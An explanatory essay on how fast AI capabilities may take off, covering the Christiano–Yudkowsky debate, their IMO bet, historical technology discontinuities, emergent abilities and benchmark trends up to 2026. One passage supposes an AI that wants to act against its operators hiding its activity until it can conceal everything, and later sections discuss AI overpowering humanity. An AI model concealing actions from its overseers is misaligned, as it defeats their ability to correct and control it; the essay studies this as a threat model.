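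Christiano expects the second situation because investors fund many attempts once a technology becomes valuable, which leaves little to gain from suddenly spending more. He applies the same reasoning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed earlier Go programs. Individual programmers had written the best earlier programs, whereas DeepMind used a large, well-equipped team. Christiano thinks the jump was still only "more like a few years", and that such jumps become harder when a company has to compete with an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars on research. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

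Yudkowsky responds that people can invest heavily in a field without funding the approach that works. When the Wright brothers built their aircraft, people were spending far more on other ways to travel. A team of about 15 people built AlphaGo with corporate computing power, and no other medium-sized group was building a similar system. He thinks someone could spend $1 billion on the method that leads to general AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if other AI research was receiving trillions.

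Competition can also be slow to remove a lead. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky asked how Nvidia could keep selling its chips at ten times their cost if competitors were so quick to fill gaps. Christiano expected the markup to shrink, because the market had historically been small and rivals had had little reason to compete for it. He admitted that he had already lost a version of this bet, since Nvidia's shares had risen 70% over the previous year, while those of the other semiconductor companies he had bought had risen 50%. The example shows that investors can see a profitable gap without closing it quickly, though it concerns a company's market position rather than a jump in technology.

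Christiano also describes an overhang that investment wouldn't remove. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing, he thinks a sudden takeoff would be very likely. The jump would come from people suddenly using a capability that had grown gradually.

### Whether a worse version comes first

Christiano argues that progress will be gradual because before there is an extremely capable AI, there will be a slightly less capable one that can already transform the world. For example, if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that could radically change the economy, because the earlier investor would have had half a year of enormous profits.

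Yudkowsky accepts the first step in some form but rejects the second. He argues that a predecessor may share nearly all of a successful system's technology and have almost none of its effect. For example, he asks which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled 10% as many transactions. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet.

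Some goals also have their own thresholds. An AI that wants to act against its operators but can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait, and it may act only when it can hide everything. Its ability to hide could improve steadily while its behaviour changed all at once. In another of his examples, an early version of an AI could have the technical skill to drive a car but be unable to get the car approved for public roads, so it would earn little money.

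Christiano responds that he only needs an earlier system that could do practically the same thing less well, not one that contained 90% of the technology. If an AI can improve itself to an extreme level in a day, he expects that an AI from years earlier could have done so in a month and would have started the process. Yudkowsky thinks the gap between mediocre and excellent self-improvement would be more like an hour or a month than years, and compares it to the small change that sets off a nuclear chain reaction.

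Christiano's argument works well for abilities that people want, can measure and can sell in an imperfect form. Translation is an example, because a poor translation has some value and a better one has more. The argument is weaker for abilities that developers don't test, regulators keep off the market or an AI conceals. Yudkowsky chose his cases because they seemed sudden, so they can't show how often jumps occur. Estimating that requires a broader historical survey.

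### A successor to language models

By 2025 language models were at the centre of an enormous industry, so it was harder to argue that nobody was investing in the path to general AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the investment may be in the wrong method. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns more like the human brain, to overtake language models. "Foom" is a nickname for a very rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability.

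Byrnes cites the brain as his evidence that such a method exists. People can work out new fields for themselves, and they read far less text than a language model is trained on. Byrnes believes a fairly simple learning method in the brain explains much of this ability. If so, researchers who found it might need much less compute than today's leading developers use, and the chips built for language models would be an overhang.

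Byrnes also answers the claim that a worse version comes first. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people write, so even a weak one can produce passable text. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes thinks making it useful at all would require most of the work needed to make it superhuman. Early versions would look like unimpressive research projects beside the best language models, and few people would pay attention to them.

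A gradualist can reply that language models may reach human level first, or that they may help find the new method, in which case its discovery would be part of a continuing acceleration. We also can't infer from the brain's existence how hard its learning method is to reproduce, or whether the first working copy would be efficient. Still, Byrnes answers the investment argument better than a general claim that some ingredient is missing, because he specifies where there may be little competition and why an early version might attract little money. Success with language models is only indirect evidence against him, because he expects them to keep improving until the other method overtakes them.

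### What each side predicts

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to help improve AI and eventually to exceed people by a very wide margin. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream forecast. The two men differ mainly over what will happen in the years before the most powerful systems appear.

Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow gradually in each field until it matches people's output. At that point, he thinks, its usefulness would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Coding assistants would start out poor, improve gradually, and greatly speed up programming before any takeover could occur. AI would also speed up its own development in stages. After it first doubled the pace of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thinks the world economy will very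 likely grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe.

Yudkowsky predicts less about this period. He wouldn't be surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years, or if they improved massively in two. AI earning trillions of dollars long before it became dangerous would conflict with his view, because he expects regulation to prevent that. He would treat a year of 10% economic growth clearly caused by AI as a sign that Christiano's picture was coming true, though he said his own model didn't rule out such a year.

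Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views are hard to test against each other because Yudkowsky's allows ordinary trends to continue until a system crosses the decisive threshold, and by then it may be too late to settle a bet. Christiano complained that someone who makes no distinctive forecasts shouldn't claim credit when events seem surprising. That is fair, though being hard to test doesn't make Yudkowsky's view false.

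Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about which trends matter. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on the debate, pointed out that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict the words in a standard set of texts. The writer Gwern replied that nobody could have said in advance at which score a useful new skill would appear. Yudkowsky agreed, arguing that smooth trends in scores are little help in predicting when surprising abilities will appear. Christiano offered instead to forecast gradual change in jobs, revenue or any other benchmark. This partly answers the objection, because those quantities are closer to what people care about, but it doesn't cover abilities that nobody has measured.

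The debate shifted some readers towards Yudkowsky without producing any new data. Astral Codex Ten reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense a 69% chance, about 4% lower than before. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7.

### The Olympiad wager

They found a clear disagreement on only one forecast, which concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% win gold.

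Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms of a bet with Yudkowsky for credit as forecasters, not money. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this. To avoid later arguments, Christiano defined the hardest problem as problem 6, or problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects.

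In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a silver-medal result close to gold. But experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. The following year, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, a Google language model worked directly from the official wording and finished within the time limit. It solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. IMO coordinators graded its answers but didn't check the model or the process that produced them. OpenAI announced the same score for its own experimental model, whose answers were graded by three former medallists.

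Yudkowsky therefore won on the main question. The deadline had caused some confusion because he had once spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano explained on a copy of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that his forecast concerned an AI built before the contest. A commenter on his original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

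Christiano's narrower forecast did better. Under his rule, the hardest problem at the 2025 IMO was problem 6, and neither Google's nor OpenAI's model solved it. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) concludes that the outcome wasn't clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems.

The mix of problems also helped the machines. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on which 5 is easy and 50 is extremely hard. The five solved problems were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the unsolved one was rated 50. Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30 from an American contest, and one of the 2024 systems had solved an IMO problem rated 40. Epoch AI concludes that the gold medals showed no clear new ability but did show better reliability, because the models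 got five proofs right with one submission each.

The result did surprise many forecasters. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* lists median forecasts for the year of the first AI gold medal, which went from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score only 30% on a much easier set of mathematics problems. But a trend that never jumps can still surprise forecasters. The same post quotes David White, a mathematician who thought the result had arrived on schedule. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, and METR's trend suggested that AI would be able to do tasks of about that length by then.

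Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, his probability of a sudden takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of AI transforming the economy by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would take a gold medal as evidence that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models. He said he would change his mind somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

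He also explained why the bet was a poor test of the larger dispute. There was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem-proving programs, which had little economic value, so a jump there wouldn't refute his claim that competition fills gaps in crowded fields. He also based his forecast largely on intuition about a subject he had never worked in.

One result can settle little, given the probabilities the two men assigned. Both thought a gold medal unlikely, and Yudkowsky gave it twice the chance that Christiano did. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, someone who had trusted them equally would now favour Yudkowsky's model by two to one. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano first recommended using these ratios, then withdrew the advice when a reader objected that neither man had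 spent much time on the question. He would have preferred a larger set of bets, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find another clear disagreement that would be settled before a takeoff.

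## How often technology and AI have jumped ahead of trend

AI Impacts surveyed past technologies to get a starting estimate of how likely jumps are in AI. Its researchers gathered candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and readers' suggestions. For each one, they collected historical figures for something measurable, such as how many pounds of cotton a worker could clean in a day. At every point in the record, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured jumps above it in years of progress at the earlier rate. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large.

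*Discontinuous progress in history*, by AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2020), covers 38 trends in about 21 areas and reports 88 jumps of more than 10 years ahead of trend, 39 of them large. But many of these stood out from records too short or noisy to predict the next value, so the researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and clear: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987.

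### Nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic flight

Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive. This figure rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years, and then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. If the earlier growth is treated as linear instead of exponential, the figure is three million years, so it is a jump on either kind of trend.

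Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump in explosive power per unit of weight that came with nuclear weapons. Fission was a new source of energy, scientists understood its potential only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a missing ingredient, but nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

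The 1919 flight needed no new physics. The aircraft averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress, which implies that liners had been gaining a little under a quarter of a knot each year. Aircraft had been getting faster and flying farther since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' first aircraft, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had had the range. By 1919 aircraft were far faster than ships, so the crossing time fell abruptly once an aircraft could fly that far.

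### What base rate the survey supports

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound on the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A smaller bias lowers the figures, because the researchers examined some trends over only part of their history.

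The records run from decades to millennia, so a rate per year is more useful than the share of trends that had jumps. On average, each trend had 0.001 large and clear jumps a year. At that rate, one measure of AI has about a 1% chance of such a jump in ten years. But researchers track many measures, and if a hundred of them were independent, the chance of at least one jump in that time would be about 63%. AI benchmarks tend to rise together, which lowers the figure, but a jump on a single test is still weak evidence that AI as a whole has jumped ahead of trend.

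The thresholds also suit slow technologies better than AI. Before 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year, so a hundred years of progress was 41 kelvin. The ECI rises by about 15 points a year, so a hundred years of progress would be 1,500 points. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 40 points apart. The survey would not count an advance worth two years of present AI progress as even a moderate jump, but such an advance could disrupt plans based on the trend.

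Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. It is apparently easier to push one feature far ahead than to make a similar leap in overall usefulness. This gives some support to Christiano's view that AI's economic value will rise gradually, but much less to a similar prediction about individual tests. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress.

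Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in a trend's growth rate. Of the fifteen trends with such changes, fourteen had at least one that coincided with a jump. The 1987 superconductor was 140 years ahead of trend, and afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

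### How steady improvement can produce a sudden score

A model may need to reach a certain level of reliability before it can complete long tasks, much as an aircraft needed a certain range to cross the Atlantic. If any mistake ruins a 50-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 0.5% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 60%.

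| Reliability per step | 5-step tasks completed | 50-step tasks completed | 500-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | almost none |
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost none |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Cutting a model's error rate per step tenfold lets it do tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves every few months, this length doubles just as often. METR's time horizon would then follow a smooth exponential, while scores on tests with fixed-length tasks would rise from near zero to near full marks, one test after another. Real tasks don't fit this pattern exactly, because AI models correct some of their mistakes and some steps are much harder than others.

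Researchers first debated such leaps as "emergent abilities." In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, on one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply only at about 2×10²² FLOP of training compute.

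Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent jumps in ability often come from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets four digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

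The reply doesn't cover every case. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), reported that even with scoring that gives partial credit, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value.

Even where a smoother measure exists, the jump may matter more. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. AI Impacts puts it more than 2,000 years ahead of the earlier trend for short messages, yet a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A merchant waiting for a single price would have cared only about the speed of short messages. Similarly, an attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network may gain nothing. The defender needs to know what share of attacks succeed,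 and that share can rise from 0.5% to 60% while the error rate per step falls gradually.

A smooth measure helps with forecasting if people know where the threshold is. Grace points out that observers could have predicted the jump from the first intercontinental missile in 1957 by following the speed of rockets, because an unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Nobody has a comparable formula that predicts a language model's abilities from its average error.

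### The public record since 2023

The ECI has risen steadily for more than two years, though faster than before. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 about 8 points higher, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. This rise of 16 points in thirteen months almost exactly matches the newer trend. METR's time horizon has also grown faster. In METR's January 2026 table, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates put the recent doubling time closer to four months.

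Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether this is real acceleration. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each predicted later results. They used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep, which combines a jump with a new growth rate, as Grace found in older technologies.

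WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models for those conditions. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of attempts. Several curves that keep bending upwards fitted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or is still accelerating.

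Scores on individual tests have risen far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for the leading models when the test was released in March 2026, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. These scores are comparable because the foundation connected each model to the games with its own standard software. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with different software that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so a large part of a sudden gain can come from outside the model.

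The step-by-step arithmetic explains much of this rise but probably not all of it. If each score were the success rate on long tasks of equal length, going from 0.5% to 62.7% would require the error rate per step to fall about elevenfold, which means halving about three and a half times. Since the rise took less than six months, the error rate would have halved about every seven weeks, roughly twice as fast as METR's time horizon has doubled. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores are not simple success rates.

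An index such as the ECI smooths out these leaps because its tests cross their thresholds at different times. Its S-shaped formula also attributes a steep rise in scores to the test where possible, rather than to a jump in ability. The index's steady trend is good evidence about the average pace of progress, but it can't rule out a sudden change in one kind of work. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a programmer who thought coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since", yet the ECI had no comparable break in December 2025.

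### Whether Claude Mythos Preview broke the trend

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On AECI, the company's internal version of the index, its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend line. At that rate, the jump was equal to about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was only about one point above the line, which is within the margin of error.

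In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI. His best guess at why Anthropic's index gives a different result is that it gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while the public one depends more on mathematics. But a reader of his post pointed out that the outside estimates used Anthropic's own scores, converted to the public scale. The two results therefore compare the same measurements with different histories, Anthropic's and the whole industry's. A company that had fallen behind could jump ahead of its own trend while only catching up with its rivals.

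Todd finds this explanation plausible, and thinks an unusually large training run could also have contributed. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Anthropic can't repeat such an increase every two months. He is more sceptical that AI had already sped up Anthropic's research enough to account for the gain.

Time horizons couldn't show whether Mythos Preview had jumped ahead of trend. Todd expected a 50% horizon of about 40 hours based on its AECI score, but METR's longest task took people about 30 hours, and METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. The scores of later models are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the existing trend line on the public index five months later, so Mythos Preview did not start a lasting break in that trend.

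### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure that it had kept private. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

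*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives an average loss per token of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Assuming natural logarithms, the models typically give each correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. These small differences compound over a text, as differences in reliability do over many steps. The recent model would give a typical 100-token passage a probability about three million times higher than GPT-4 would.

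Pachocki connects particular values with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Gwern raised the same point against Barnett, but Pachocki has access to the company's own data.

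Log-perplexity has not improved smoothly either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi observes that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. Over much of the flat period the ECI was climbing, from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5. The two measures can both be right, because perplexity measures only pre-training and misses the gains from teaching models to reason at length. Those gains kept overall capability rising while progress from pre-training stalled, so there may be no single smooth quantity beneath the jumps in test scores.

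OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. OpenAI calculated these values on its own internal code, so they are weaker evidence about other kinds of text. Zvi reports a concern that the series may not correct for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Zvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Microsoft has since reported 0.819 for its own model on the same data. This makes the two companies' models comparable but doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures for its earlier models.

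The link between perplexity and particular abilities is also less certain than the dates suggest. As Zvi notes, everything about these models has been improving at once, so an ability that appears when perplexity reaches 0.76 may depend on something else that changed in the same months.

### Research mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is the most striking case. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. According to Pachocki, once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76, it "started producing groundbreaking results", one after another. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published 722 manuscripts. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis,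 an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

The Riemann proof has had a strong independent check. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. People had to check separately that the theorem in the file was the Riemann Hypothesis, because Lean can't verify that. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain and use the language, certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independent checking programs, including two that have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument.

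Their certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge says the method also proves a generalised version, on which many other theorems depend. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. It also reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof. Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

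Other results have had less scrutiny. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of its manuscripts and warned that the rest could contain errors. Zvi describes a dispute over whether one OpenAI paper builds new theory or omits earlier work it should have cited.

Smaller successes came first. In November 2025, Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025) reported that a team including the mathematician Terence Tao had tried AlphaEvolve, an AI system, on 67 problems. It mostly rediscovered the best known solutions and improved on a few. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a December claim by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt that was still awaiting peer review. In August 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.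 The same article gives a timeline for the full proof from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge also did part of the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude then worked out a crucial part of the construction. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together than of what the AI could have done alone.

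A famous problem is either solved or unsolved, so partial progress doesn't show in the result. Automatic checking can make the change even sharper. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes only 0.5% of tasks. If a checker catches every mistake and allows three independent attempts at each step, reliability per step rises to 99.9% and the same model completes 95% of tasks. Lean provides this kind of check for mathematics, but most other work has no equivalent, so the leap in mathematics doesn't imply a similar one in medicine or management.

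A threshold effect may not fully explain the run of proofs. Perplexity had also been falling unusually fast, so the models probably improved in larger steps than before. Working out how much of the change came from the models would require earlier models' success rates on the same open problems, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* does not give. Even if earlier models had solved none of the problems, that would not prove a jump, since a model that gets 49 of a proof's 50 steps right also scores zero. Mathematicians would have to go back to the failed attempts and judge how close each one came.

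## Why continuous progress need not be slow

In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, cited gradual progress as a reason for optimism about AI. Each GPT model had improved on the last by a fairly predictable amount, so he doubted that AI would leap from below human level to far above it. He suggested rough dates of the 2030s for human genius level and the 2040s for AI that could kill everyone. Tom Davidson replied in Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that he didn't expect a break in the trend either, but he thought AI would take less than a year to go from matching experts at AI research to being able to overthrow humanity easily.

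Alexander later accepted that "slow takeoff" was a misleading name for such a future. Astral Codex Ten compares that future to Mount Everest, where height changes very little from one millimetre to the next, but the mountain is still steep.

The full argument from smooth progress to a short takeoff has five premises:

1. Continuity limits the size of each step, but not how steep the rise is.
2. The distance from ordinary to expert human ability is small compared with what AI gains in a year.
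3. The hardware that trains a model can afterwards run a very large number of copies.
4. A quantity that changes smoothly can cross a threshold at which a system begins to behave differently.
5. A developer can set the copies to work on AI research, and nothing offsets their effect.

### Small steps on a steep slope

Suppose three quantities grow smoothly, one doubling every 24 months, one every 4 months and one every month.

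| Doubling time | Growth in a day | Growth in a year | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.1% | 1.4 times | 20 years |
| 4 months | 0.6% | 8 times | 3 years 4 months |
| 1 month | 2.3% | 4,096 times | 10 months |

None of the curves jumps. Even the steepest, a hypothetical one that doubles every month, gains only 2.3% a day. The middle curve is close to recent estimates for METR's time horizon. Spending can grow nearly as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months.

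A smooth curve can surprise people if it bends, although a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of "surprise". Suppose a quantity has been doubling every four months and begins to double every month. After one month it is three months ahead of the old trend, and after a year it is three years ahead. Someone who checks only once a year sees what looks like a three-year jump, even though monthly checks would let them notice the change and redraw the trend.

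Christiano's reasons for expecting small steps don't limit how fast progress can be either. Competition makes progress smoother by closing the gaps between rivals, but it also speeds progress up by increasing spending.

### How wide the human range is

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes Yudkowsky's argument that the human range of intelligence is narrow. It took far more evolution to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee than from an average person to Einstein, although people tend to imagine the four as roughly evenly spaced. An AI that reached mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might therefore reach average human level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day.

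AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human player. A 1957 program had a beginner's rating of about 800, though that figure comes from a chart with no stated source, and no program's rating passed the best human rating until 2006. Programs gained about 43 rating points a year over that period and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The figures come from different lists, but they don't suggest that programs improved faster within the human range than beyond it.

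AI also took decades to cross the range of human skill in other games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years from beginner to champion level, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years. In the video game StarCraft, programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020).

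Some crossings of the human range were much faster, but they covered only part of it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in image classification. Go programs spent decades below professional level. In September 2015, none had yet beaten a professional without a handicap. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

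People could differ greatly in intelligence even though their brains are nearly identical. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Harmful mutations could likewise cause large differences in intelligence. Runners' bodies are also built alike, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

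But the premise compares the human range with a year of AI progress, and AI could cross that range quickly even if it is wide by biological standards. Slate Star Codex cites a sample of 46 men whose brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread is roughly as large as the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee, yet the largest brain was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest. Astral Codex Ten reports that, judging by brain size and neuron numbers, the difference between less and more able people corresponds to less than a tenfold difference in training compute. A tenfold increase takes about seven months if effective compute grows 50 times a year, and about thirteen months if it grows 8 times a year.

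Brain size is a poor guide to ability, so this calculation is weak evidence. It does suggest why the games may be misleading. A commenter on Slate Star Codex points out that early chess programs worked mainly by trying every sequence of moves to a certain depth. If each position allows 30 moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, each extra move requires about ten years of hardware progress. Real programs skipped many sequences and did better, but the example shows how exponential growth in hardware can produce slow gains in play.

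AI abilities are also uneven. Slate Star Codex gave the example in 2017 of self-driving cars, which judged distances better than people but coped worse with ice or animals on the road. Such a system can average human level for years, and a developer that wants to replace a whole researcher has to wait for the system's weakest necessary skill to improve. The evidence therefore shows AI quickly crossing part of the human range in some fields, but not the whole range. Even a wide human range would mostly delay the start of the period that Davidson estimates at less than a year, because that period begins when AI already matches experts.

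### How many copies the training hardware can run

The number of copies that the training hardware can run depends on how fast it performed arithmetic during training and how much arithmetic each copy needs:

copies = training FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × FLOP per token × tokens per second for each copy).

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days. The chips perform about 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP a second. If the model uses a trillion of its parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP each, one token takes 2×10¹² FLOP. A copy that produces 10 tokens a second needs 2×10¹³ FLOP a second, so the same chips can run nearly six million copies.

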